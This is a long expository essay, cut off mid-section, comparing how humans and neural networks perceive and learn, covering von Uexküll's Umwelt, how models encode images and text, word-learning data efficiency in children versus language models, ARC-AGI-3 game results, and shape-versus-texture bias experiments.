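# How artificial minds could differ from human minds in perception, sensing and mistakes

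## What it means to compare how people and machines perceive

Machine perception is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with extracting information about the world from pictures, sounds, text and other signals. Researchers have worked on it since at least the 1950s. Machines now do about as well as people on many narrow tasks, such as naming the main object in a photograph. But a machine with the same score as a person may reach the right answer from cues that no person would use, and it may fail on pictures that any child could name. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists try to measure such differences, partly to learn whether these machines can stand in for the brain in experiments, and partly because people now depend on them. The larger question is what a general AI (a system able to learn and do most of the mental work that people can) would detect in its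 surroundings and what it would miss.

### Perceptual worlds

The Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll introduced the idea that creatures in the same meadow live in different perceptual worlds. His best-known example, in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934), is the tick, which finds a mammal to feed on without using its colour, shape or voice. Light-sensitive skin guides the eyeless female up to the tip of a twig, where she waits. When a mammal passes underneath, she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off, and drops. If she lands on something warm, she searches for a hairless spot and burrows in to feed. If she lands on something cold, she climbs back up.

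Von Uexküll's word for such a world was *Umwelt*, and he pictured it as a soap bubble around each animal. Another translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, calls it "a piece cut out of its surroundings". In this basic sense an Umwelt, or perceptual world, is everything in its surroundings that a given perceiver can detect and respond to. (The formal definition also takes in what the animal does.)

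Von Uexküll's 1934 account of the tick turned out to be too simple. He thought that ticks had no sense of taste, but the neuroscientist Carola Städele, interviewed for The Transmitter's *The secret sensory world of ticks*, lists taste receptors among their senses, along with touch-sensitive hairs all over the body and a response to the carbon dioxide in breath. Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, added radiant heat, and estimated that a female lone star tick could detect an adult human from up to four metres away under ideal conditions. Earlier experimenters had looked for this sense and concluded that it did not exist. Their heat source was a warm tube wrapped in foil and cellophane, and when Carr and Salgado rebuilt this setup with water at 37°C, a thermal camera measured the wrapped surface at 24.6°C. The ticks had failed a test that gave them barely any signal to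 detect, and someone testing a machine could wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability for the same reason.

Von Uexküll would probably have denied that a machine can have an Umwelt, since he held that only a living subject perceives. But *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) extends the word to artificial neural networks. A bee detects ultraviolet patterns on flowers and misses red because of its eyes and its way of life. On the paper's account, a network similarly picks up some regularities and misses others because of its design, training data and training goal.

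### How a picture and a sentence reach a model

A neural network is a program that uses many adjustable numbers to turn an input into an output. Training on examples sets those numbers. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), by Christina Funke, Judy Borowski and colleagues, describes training a network to tell drawings with a closed outline from drawings with an open one. The team started with ResNet-50, a standard network that had already learned to sort photographs, and ran it through 14,000 drawings ten times. After each batch, the training program compared the network's outputs with the right answers, calculated which way each adjustable number would have to move to shrink the error, and moved it a little. Nobody wrote down a rule for what makes an outline closed, so the network could learn to use any difference between the two sets of drawings,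 whether or not a person would have thought of it. A language model learns in the same way at first, except that the right answer is the next piece of text.

Models that take pictures and text have to convert both into one format. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on a model meant to run on a user's own device, describes the steps for a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels, or about 200,000 points with three numbers for the colour of each. The software cuts the photograph into 1,024 squares, called image patches, 14 pixels on a side. A 50-layer network, the encoder, turns each patch into a list of 1,536 numbers that also includes information from other patches. The model then combines each block of four neighbouring lists into one and converts the result into the kind of list its language model accepts. This leaves 256 lists, each representing a square of 28 by 28 pixels.

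Other designs compress the image more. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 starts from an image with four times as many pixels and reduces it to the same 256 lists by averaging. If a small detail is lost in the averaging, the language model can't recover it from those lists.

Software cuts a sentence such as "The tick smells butyric acid" into tokens, the units of text that a language model receives. Common words usually stay whole, while a rare one like "butyric" will probably be split into fragments. Each token has its own row of numbers in a large table. *NeoMME* (2026) describes a single network for text and images in which each row holds 256 numbers. The network converts each row to the same length as the lists of numbers for its image patches. Language models mostly don't receive individual letters, so they have to learn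 what they can about spelling indirectly.

From this point the picture and the sentence are the same sort of object. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) describes how a model joins the lists for the patches and the tokens into one sequence and adds information on roughly where each patch sat. The model also has to learn through training how the picture lists and the text lists match. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) takes as its starting point a model called LLaVA. In LLaVA's first training stage, the developers left the picture encoder and the language model unchanged and used pairs of images and texts to train only the converter between them.

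Human vision is sharp and sensitive to colour at the centre but blurred and nearly colour-blind towards the edge, whereas a digital image may be equally sharp all over, as the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Bosch and colleagues explain that processing the whole view at central sharpness would take a brain about ten times larger. Because only the centre is sharp, the eye keeps moving, and the head and body move too. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews a school of thought that considers this movement the most important thing about perception. The psychologist James Gibson argued that animals perceive their surroundings in terms of what they can do there. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argued that perceiving is something an organism does, whereas others had treated it as passive.

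The contrast is only partial. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025) presents AdaptiveNN, a network that selects which parts of a picture to examine. People, whose eyes move, also chose the framing of most of the photographs that networks learn from.

### Four kinds of difference

People and machines can differ in how much experience they have had, in the channel through which signals reach them, in the features they rely on, and in the pattern of their errors. These differences should be considered separately, because finding one proves little about the others. Two networks can learn from the same photographs and still rely on different features. For example, a network can score well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use for training and testing, by relying on either shape or texture. Two perceivers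 can each get nine pictures in ten right and fail on different ones (researchers measure the overlap as error consistency). A person may also miss a faint pattern only because the screen or the eye lost it. That difference lies in the channel, and we can't infer from it how the mind would have handled the pattern if it had arrived.

Firestone's paper is about this last kind of confusion. It uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. English speakers get lost in a sentence with three nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they know all the grammar in it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Other failures do reflect a lack of competence. When researchers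 suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech, they raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

Firestone argues that we should take the same care with machines, checking whether a limit on input or output produced a strange error before treating it as a sign of an alien mind. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) extends the argument to language models.

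Researchers can just as easily mistake a matching result for a matching mechanism. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in the journal version of *Five points to check*, mention a network that reproduced the rotating snakes illusion, a still picture that seems to turn. In people the illusion depends on small eye movements or blinks. The network had no eyes to move, so it must have reproduced the illusion through a different mechanism. In their checklist, they ask researchers to isolate the property under study, align the test conditions, remember that a mechanism which is enough for a task may not be necessary for it, test the result in new settings, and resist reading human habits into machines.

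Their test with closed outlines shows why the last two matter. Nineteen people saw two drawings in quick succession and reported which one held the closed outline; they were right 88% of the time. The trained network, judging one drawing at a time, scored 99.95%. It still did well when the outlines had more edges or, up to a certain size, were curved. But its accuracy fell to around chance when the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, while people shown white lines in place of black ones scored 91%. Without these last changes, the researchers might have concluded that the network had learned what "closed" means.

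Funke and colleagues trained a second network to find out what the first had learned instead. The second network could use only small windows of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to follow an outline around, but its accuracy was still close to 90%. This was possible because all the distracting lines in the drawings were fairly long, so a loose end on a short line meant that the outline was open. A shortcut is a cue like this one, which predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task as people understand it. The first network apparently did not rely on this particular shortcut, since it correctly classified drawings that the second got wrong, but nobody established how it did solve the task.

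Experts can also disagree about which failures reflect a real gap in competence. Firestone's candidate for such a gap was judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine networks on problems with simple shapes. The networks learned to tell whether one shape lay inside another, but stayed at or near chance on same versus different. People need six examples to learn one of these problems, but the best network had not learned it after a million. Firestone considered whether blurred vision, unequal answer options or a task tailored to people could explain the result, found that none did, and called the difference deep.

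Funke and colleagues gave the same family of problems to ResNet-50, which has many more layers than the networks Kim's group had used, and it exceeded 90% accuracy on every problem after training on 28,000 images. Firestone knew of this result and classed it as inefficient brute force. That criticism has some merit, because with only 1,000 images ResNet-50 did worse on same-different problems than on spatial ones. But an adult who needs six examples also has a lifetime of visual experience, while the network had only been trained on ImageNet beforehand. The result refutes the claim that such networks cannot learn the same-different relation. They still need many more examples than people do, but that difference is hard to interpret until someone has measured how much experience people bring to the task.

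### What a fair comparison requires

The first condition to match is viewing time. A network that processes an image in a single pass can't take a second look, so experimenters show people each picture only briefly. In the outline test, people saw each drawing for a tenth of a second and had 1.2 seconds to answer. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) used brief displays for the same reason when 32 people picked the odd image out of a set, and it excluded every answer that took longer than two seconds. A brief display would be the wrong match for a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and people compared with such a model should get time to look again.

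People and machines can seem to perceive an image differently only because they were given different answer options. Some networks label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which no person asked to describe the pattern would say, but the network can only choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people a list containing the network's label and others drawn at random, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. When people have to choose from a list, though, some of their correct answers are lucky guesses. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) deals with this by adding a "Cannot tell" button to its test.

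People also disagree with one another, so any score for how closely a machine matches them needs a human-to-human baseline. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) draws on a test in which people judge which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original. Inconsistency in the human judgements limits the highest possible score to 83%, so a model at 80% is close to the maximum, though it would look mediocre if the maximum were assumed to be 100%. The AdaptiveNN study included a human baseline in its design. Judges had to pick out the machine's behaviour from a pair, and in some trials, without the judges' knowledge, both examples came from people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls leaving out this baseline "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

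Even the choice of pictures can bias a comparison between people and machines. Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At the last small cut, people's recognition fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while machines given the same crops lost only 0.14. The crops had been chosen from people's responses, so this gap did not necessarily show a basic difference in how the two recognise things. When Funke and colleagues let a network find its own smallest recognisable crops, its drop was 0.99. That figure needs some caution, because it measures one network's confidence rather than the share of people who answered correctly, and only three of the nine original photographs they could use gave the network a recognisable starting point. Still, the sharp drop is not unique to people, although people and machines rely on different parts of the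 picture.

Researchers study these differences in many ways. Some count the words and images that children and machines take in, or train machines on what a chick or a child sees. Others give people and machines the same altered pictures, compute inputs on which the two will disagree, or take measurements inside the models. Still others test the strongest current systems, record mistakes made at work, or demonstrate machines that detect signals no person can sense. Philosophers argue over whether any of this would apply to a general AI.

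## How much experience children and machines need to learn

Nobody can count all the experience that an adult brings to a same-different problem. Words are the easiest part to count, because researchers can record a family at home and transcribe the speech.

### Counting words and bytes

The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimates from transcripts of 42 children's daily lives that adults address about 1,537 words an hour to a young child (*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, 2026). A child who is awake twelve hours a day would therefore hear roughly 561,000 of these words a month, or 20 million by the third birthday. Families differ a good deal, and Frank's approximate upper bound for age three is 30 to 40 million.

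*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) reports that large language models train on one trillion to ten trillion words. Ten trillion is 250,000 to 330,000 times Frank's upper bound for a child and about 500,000 times the figure for the average child, who would have to listen for 1.5 million years to hear that many words. The ratio is smaller for older children. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 13-year-old has encountered between 100 million and a billion words, so a model trained on ten trillion gets 10,000 to 100,000 times as many.

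These ratios probably overstate the data gap, meaning how much more experience a machine needs than a person to reach a similar ability. A model trained on ten trillion words can also write software and answer questions about contract law, which no three-year-old can do. Measuring the gap properly requires training a model on only as many words as a child hears, then testing what it can do.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, makes a different objection, which is that children learn from much more than words. He has given several versions of his estimate since 2024. By age four, a child has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. About two million nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain, and if each carries one byte per second, the child's brain has received about 115 trillion bytes. A model trained on ten trillion English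 words, at around six bytes each, has received 60 trillion. On these assumptions the child has received about twice as much data as the model. In an earlier version he assumed ten bytes per fibre per second, which would make it about twenty times as much.

LeCun's estimate depends heavily on a rough guess about nerve fibres, and it treats all bytes as equal, which they clearly aren't. By this method, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing from them. All the speech that an average child hears in three years, written out as text, would take up about as many bytes as that minute of vision. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) also points out that blind children acquire language, so sight isn't necessary for learning to talk. The estimate is a good reason not to say that children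 learn about *the world* from little data, but it does much less to explain how they learn grammar and vocabulary from so few words.

### Why new words get cheaper for children

Frank's own explanation is that children get better at learning words as they grow, while language models don't. He starts from an older idea in which each word is a bucket. Every time a child hears the word, a drop falls into its bucket, and when the bucket is full the child can say the word. Some words have bigger buckets. In the simplest version every drop is the same size, but Frank lets the drops grow as the child gets older, so hearing a word at age two counts for more than hearing it at age one.

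The mathematics comes from a standard way of scoring tests, in which each child has an ability and each word has a difficulty:

odds that the child says the word = e^(ability − difficulty)

The odds are the chance that the child says the word divided by the chance that the child doesn't. Ability then depends on age:

ability = starting efficiency + acceleration exponent × log(age ÷ 18 months) + log(waking hours per month)

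The starting efficiency and the acceleration exponent differ from child to child. The 18 months are a reference point, and the waking hours are a constant (365 a month). If we substitute the second line into the first, the odds are proportional to age raised to the exponent. The drops stay the same size if the exponent is 1, and later experience counts for more if it is above 1.

When a child's age doubles, an exponent of 1 doubles the odds that the child says a given word, while an exponent of 11 multiplies them by 2 to the power of 11, or about 2,000. If a 12-month-old has a 1% chance of saying a word, the chance at 24 months would be about 2% with an exponent of 1 and about 95% with an exponent of 11.

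Frank fitted the model to checklists on which parents had marked the words their children said. The data covered 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child had at least three checklists from different ages, because one checklist isn't enough to tell whether a child started ahead or is speeding up. Across the five datasets, the average exponent ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. When Frank fixed it at 1, the model fit far worse and predicted that children would learn the last of these toddler words at 254 months, or about 21 years old.

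Frank trained GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, from scratch on 24 million words from CHILDES, an archive of recorded conversations with children. These words approximate what a three-year-old has heard. In place of parents' checklist reports, Frank tracked how well the model predicted each checklist word in conversations held back from training, as training went on. The steepness of that improvement, which has the same units as the children's exponent, was around 1 for most words.

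The model went through the same text many times, which could be a problem, so Frank also trained 180 separate models on amounts of text from half a million to 24 million words. He again found no acceleration. Each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the error that more text could still remove, and this share was the same for small and large amounts, whereas the equivalent share in children rose. The contrast remained when Frank applied the models' measure to the children, with two of the English datasets still giving raw exponents of 8.2 and 10.2.

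I would be more careful about what causes the difference.

The evidence is a statistical fit, not an experiment, and parents' reports mix up knowing a word with being able to pronounce it. More importantly, the children's exponent measures growth with *age*. Frank can treat age as a stand-in for words heard because adults talk to children at a fairly steady rate, but a two-year-old also has a better memory and processes speech faster than a one-year-old. GPT-2 does not mature in this way. Possible causes of the acceleration, according to Frank, include maturation and known words making new ones easier to learn, but we can't tell from his data how much each contributes. His models were also tiny by current standards, with 124 million adjustable numbers, so their exponent of about 1 may not hold for the largest models.

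Trained models can also pick up a word from a prompt, with no further training. In 2020 GPT-3, a much larger successor, wrote sensible sentences with invented words after being given their definitions. This closely resembles Frank's example of a preschooler who hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeats it the next day. Unlike the learning Frank measured, however, it leaves the model's adjustable numbers unchanged, and the new word is lost afterwards unless someone supplies it again. Frank argues that this ability usually emerges only after training on far more words than a child ever hears, though he allows that training aimed directly at fast word learning may also produce it.

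### Models trained on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests each year how much a model can learn from a realistic number of words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, with limits of 10 million and 100 million words. Contestants may still go through the text ten times and use as much computing power as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), whereas a child hears most conversations once. Much of the text also differs from what children hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) puts the developmentally plausible share of the first edition at 39%. The early contests used only English, but the organisers dropped that limit for the fourth edition, according to their call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

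In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on speech closer to what children hear, using transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose young children had worn head-mounted cameras. A model trained on a single family's speech chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 55% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Training on all the families' speech raised this to 67%, but the score on a test of basic world knowledge stayed at 50%.

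The model's training data was too limited to show that a child's experience teaches nothing about the world. All 20 families together supplied about 2.8 million tokens, only around five months of speech at Frank's average rate, and the model got none of the sights, sounds and actions that went with the words. When Feng and colleagues switched to artificial dialogues between children and caregivers, in amounts from 10 million to 200 million words, scores rose on all their tests, including world knowledge. But GPT-4 wrote those dialogues, so the small models may have learned second-hand some of what GPT-4 had learned from its own vast training text.

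A model trained on so little text often learns patterns specific to its source. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained 144 small models, each on 100,000 words from one of 16 children's homes. For all 16 homes, models predicted new speech from their own home better than speech from other homes. The average advantage was 0.77 bits per word, so the models gave the actual words about 1.7 times as much probability. Words missing from a model's training text made up 6% of the test but accounted for about 95% of the advantage. Some of these will have been names and household terms, and some were probably transcription errors.

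Feng and Frank attribute the specialisation mainly to vocabulary and word patterns. A program that only counts runs of up to five words reproduced most of the pattern of which homes were easy or hard to predict from which others (the correlation was 0.91). The specialisation therefore need not mean that each model had developed its own small perceptual world. Feng and Frank also found no sign that some homes taught better grammar than others.

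Children also speak, and adults respond. Mayer Martins and colleagues tried to imitate this by having a small model tell stories while a larger model, Llama 3.1, graded them for readability, coherence and creativity. The small model had already been trained on 90 million words of ordinary text. After another million words of input in the storytelling phase, its stories earned higher grades than those of a model trained on 500 million words without feedback.

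That is a striking number, but I'd discount it for two reasons.

The small model was trained to improve the same grades used to measure its success, and its teacher had already trained on trillions of words. The feedback also left most of the standard grammar scores roughly unchanged, and it gave almost no benefit to a model that had trained on only 20 million words beforehand.

### Grammar and the head start from evolution

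Long before language models existed, linguists argued that the language children hear is too limited to explain what they learn. This "poverty of the stimulus" argument goes back to Chomsky. For example, to turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front, although "did" comes first. A child could easily form the wrong rule (move the first auxiliary verb), because sentences that would rule it out are extremely rare, making up less than 0.1% of what children hear by one count. Yet children apply the right rule consistently from about age four and a half. Chomsky and his followers concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of how grammar works.

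Yang and colleagues tested the argument on machines. They built datasets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, and removed the sentences that directly demonstrate the rules. They then tested whether models trained on this text preferred the correct sentence in pairs that differed only in grammar. With 10 million words, GPT-2-style models beat chance on all four constructions tested. They were only slightly above chance on questions like the one above, at 56% correct, but the result counts against the claim that only a learner with inborn grammar could make any progress on these rules.

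More text improved accuracy on some constructions but not others. When the researchers left the rare sentences in, accuracy on words like "himself" and "herself" rose from 53% at 10 million words to 73% at 100 million, but accuracy on questions went from 55% to 52%, which is no better than guessing. GPT-5.4, which was trained on far more text, scored over 90% on every part of the test. Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the models' percentages directly with children's, because the experiments differ, but they conclude that children learn most of these constructions from less data.

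Children may seem to learn efficiently only because we count their experience from birth. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that much of what animals can do is not learned during their lives. A colt can stand and walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt without being taught. These abilities come from hundreds of millions of years of evolutionary trial and error, and animals inherit the results through their genomes. If he is right, training a neural network from scratch corresponds to evolution and childhood together, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair.

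The objection is a good one, but the genome can hold only a little information. Its roughly three billion letters would fit into 750 million bytes, one eighty-thousandth of the space our ten trillion words would take up. Zador himself stressed that this is far too little to list the brain's connections one by one, so the genome has to supply general rules for wiring. It can't supply vocabulary either, since a baby will learn whichever language the family speaks. Evolution could plausibly have provided a better way of learning, which would explain why children need so much less data than machines but wouldn't reduce the amount machines need.

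Yang and colleagues tried three reasonable ways to give language models the head start that children may have. They trained one model on nested brackets before it saw any English, steered another towards the grammatical structure of each sentence, and made a third concentrate on nearby words at first, to imitate a young child's limited memory. The changes improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four constructions that had motivated the argument, so these three ideas don't account for children's advantage.

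### Learning by acting

Games allow a more direct comparison, because we can count how much a person and a machine each play a game that is new to both. In 2015 the company DeepMind presented a program that had learned 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score, playing each for the equivalent of about 38 days. The professional tester whose scores served as the human benchmark had practised each game for about two hours, so the program needed more than 400 times as much play. This became a standard example of how inefficient machine learning is, but by 2021 a program called EfficientZero could beat the human benchmark on average across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play in each.

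The most demanding current test of this kind is a set of puzzle games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. To keep earlier knowledge from helping too much, the designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. At least two people, playing independently, beat each game, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

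The score is calculated by dividing the number of actions people take by the number the machine takes, then squaring the result, so a machine that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1%. In March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%.

Some of that failure came from the test setup. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when it could retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories of play. With those settings, it solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. Taking the earlier score as a lack of competence would be the kind of mistake Firestone warned about, because a limit on the model's memory had hidden what it could do.

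Then the gap closed. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newer model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in a setup that preserves its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. It worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in its own shorthand. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% in the second setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). An open-source entry that runs offline won the accompanying competition with a score of 72.56%.

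Machines no longer always need more experience than people to master something new. For these games, the best models need less, if we start counting when the game begins. The same choice of starting point made children look so efficient, and here it favours the machine. The action count leaves out the trillions of words GPT-6 Astra was trained on and the years each human player lived before the game.

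A comparison of how much experience people and machines need may also leave out a machine's earlier practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that models had such practice for the two earlier versions of its test, which used static grids. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the test's number code for colours, though its instructions hadn't mentioned the code, so puzzles of this type must have been well represented in its training. For the newer games, the official score comes from environments that the models' developers can't see in advance. This prevents models from memorising the solutions, but they could still have trained on many games of the same general kind.

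The games also require little perceptual skill, because the designers wanted to test reasoning. Each frame has just 4,096 cells in at most 16 colours, and nothing changes while the player is thinking.

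## Showing people and machines the same altered pictures

Experimenters alter photographs, show the same ones to people and networks, and compare the answers. They do this to find out what people and networks rely on when they look at a photograph, which grids of coloured cells can't show.

### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known of these experiments, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), put an object's shape in conflict with its surface texture. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, passes small filters across a picture and combines their outputs over many layers. In some tests, such networks could still name photographs in which the object's overall shape had been destroyed, but did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and lose almost all the texture. These results didn't fit many researchers' assumption that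 the networks assembled edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

A network trained on photographs may fail on a sketch simply because its training included no sketches, so sketches alone were not a conclusive test. The team therefore made pictures that looked more like photographs but supported two conflicting answers. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles, and used a program to repaint the objects with the textures. This produced 1,280 pictures, including a cat with elephant skin.

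Ten people saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise meant to cut off further processing. They then clicked on one of 16 icons, such as a cat, a clock or a truck. Their instructions explained that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures, and the team summed up the answers as a shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

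For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among these two kinds, so any other answer, such as "knife", is excluded. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks. Many answers were excluded, since a good share of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

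The result became the standard account of how machine vision differs from ours, with people relying on shape and networks on texture. But putting two cues in conflict only shows which one has more influence, and texture may have had more because of how the experimenters made the pictures.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, pointed out three flaws in the design. The repainting transferred more than texture, so a boat repainted with chairs also picked up colours and bits of outline from the chairs. The texture also covered the background, so the networks had evidence for the texture answer across the whole picture but evidence for the shape answer only where the object was. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

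The background does seem to matter. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on versions of the pictures with texture only inside the object's outline. Without any change to the networks, shape bias rose about as much as it does when developers train a network on pictures with misleading textures.

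Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time, rather than making different kinds compete. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly spares edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into nine squares and shuffled them. Using 36 squares also broke up local shapes, such as the outline of an ear. Twenty people saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose from an alphabetical list of names, with an extra button for "not clear". No one saw two versions of the same photograph.

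The table gives each perceiver's accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of its accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, EfficientNet is a family of compact ones, and CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
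| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when pictures were cut into 36 squares and shuffled, but only a fifth when texture was smoothed away. This suggests that it didn't rely mainly on texture, since shuffling leaves the texture within each square intact. CLIP's results were close to people's in every column. EfficientNet is also newer than ResNet-50, but its result was 24%, so being newer wasn't enough by itself to bring a model close to people.

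The study's title claims more than these numbers support. ResNet-50 with basic training lost 20% of its accuracy when the filter reduced the texture, while people lost 2%, so the network did rely more on texture. By the team's own measures, the filter also left about half of the texture in place, and removing all of it might have lowered accuracy further. Shuffling also creates false edges wherever two squares meet. Some of the newer networks may have had an advantage here, because their training had included pictures with pieces cut out.

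The two ResNet-50s share one design, but modern training raised the share of accuracy kept without local shape from 28% to 62%. The weakness therefore can't be an unavoidable result of the design. We don't know which part of the training helped, because the modern recipe changed several things at once.

The subject of the training pictures also affects which features a network relies on. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on medical images, it relied more on colour than networks trained on everyday photographs did. It relied more on texture when they trained it on pictures of the ground from above. This makes sense, since a field and a housing estate differ much more in pattern than in outline.

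### What a ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the shape-bias formula also has problems. A network that correctly names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%. A network that names 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures has the same shape bias, though it is far better at both. So if a network's shape bias rises after a change in training, the network may only have become worse at recognising textures.

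Limiting the choice of answers also raises the networks' scores. If a network's top answer is "rabbit", followed by "cat", and the test has no category for rabbits, the network gets credit for "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet labels, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the same networks had scored 20% for shape and 30% for texture.

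Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in such pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People apparently couldn't identify many of the textures. This may account for some of the 95.9% in the original experiment, since someone who can't identify the texture has little choice but to answer with the shape.

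Their replacement test has 6,000 pictures, each of which isolates either a shape or a texture. The shapes come from objects that people recognise by their form, such as hourglasses, and the textures from objects with a distinctive surface, such as strawberries. People agreed much better on these pictures, with agreement of 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. Convolutional networks, choosing from all 1,000 labels, named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average. They did better on textures, but they clearly recognise shapes too. The gap could also be partly due to which objects were chosen, because the shapes and textures come from different ones.

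Kim and colleagues make the same complaint about the ratios in Burgert's experiment, which reports accuracy relative to a starting level. The complaint is weaker there because all the networks initially got between 86% and 95% of the original photographs right, so networks with equal ratios can't have very unequal abilities.

### Rearranging the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues designed a test of how well a network perceives whole shapes, regardless of how it uses texture. They used an image generator to make pictures from 16 square pieces that show one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores on a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, a guess has a 1 in 81 chance of success. A network that uses only the contents of each piece, and ignores how the pieces fit together, will give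 the same answer for both pictures and fail.

ResNet-50 succeeded on 16.7% of the 72 pairs. The highest-scoring networks approached the human level, and two of them, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP, reached 77.8%. Both learned from pictures paired with text. SigLIP is a vision transformer, a design that can combine information from distant parts of an image. Another vision transformer of the same size, trained on ordinary category labels, succeeded on only 23.6% of the pairs, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (75% and 76%).

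Doshi and colleagues tested whether networks could solve these puzzles from clues at the seams, where two pieces touch. Networks that can only use windows of up to 33 pixels, wide enough to straddle a seam, scored between 1% and 6%. The team also interfered with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels that normally solved 61% of the pairs. Its score fell sharply when patches in its middle layers could exchange information only with their near neighbours, so it seems to depend on relations across the picture.

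Methods that raise shape bias in the elephant-skin test barely improved these scores. Two tests meant to measure sensitivity to shape can therefore rank the same networks quite differently, so a claim that a network "uses shape" means little unless we know which test it passed.

### Counting shared mistakes

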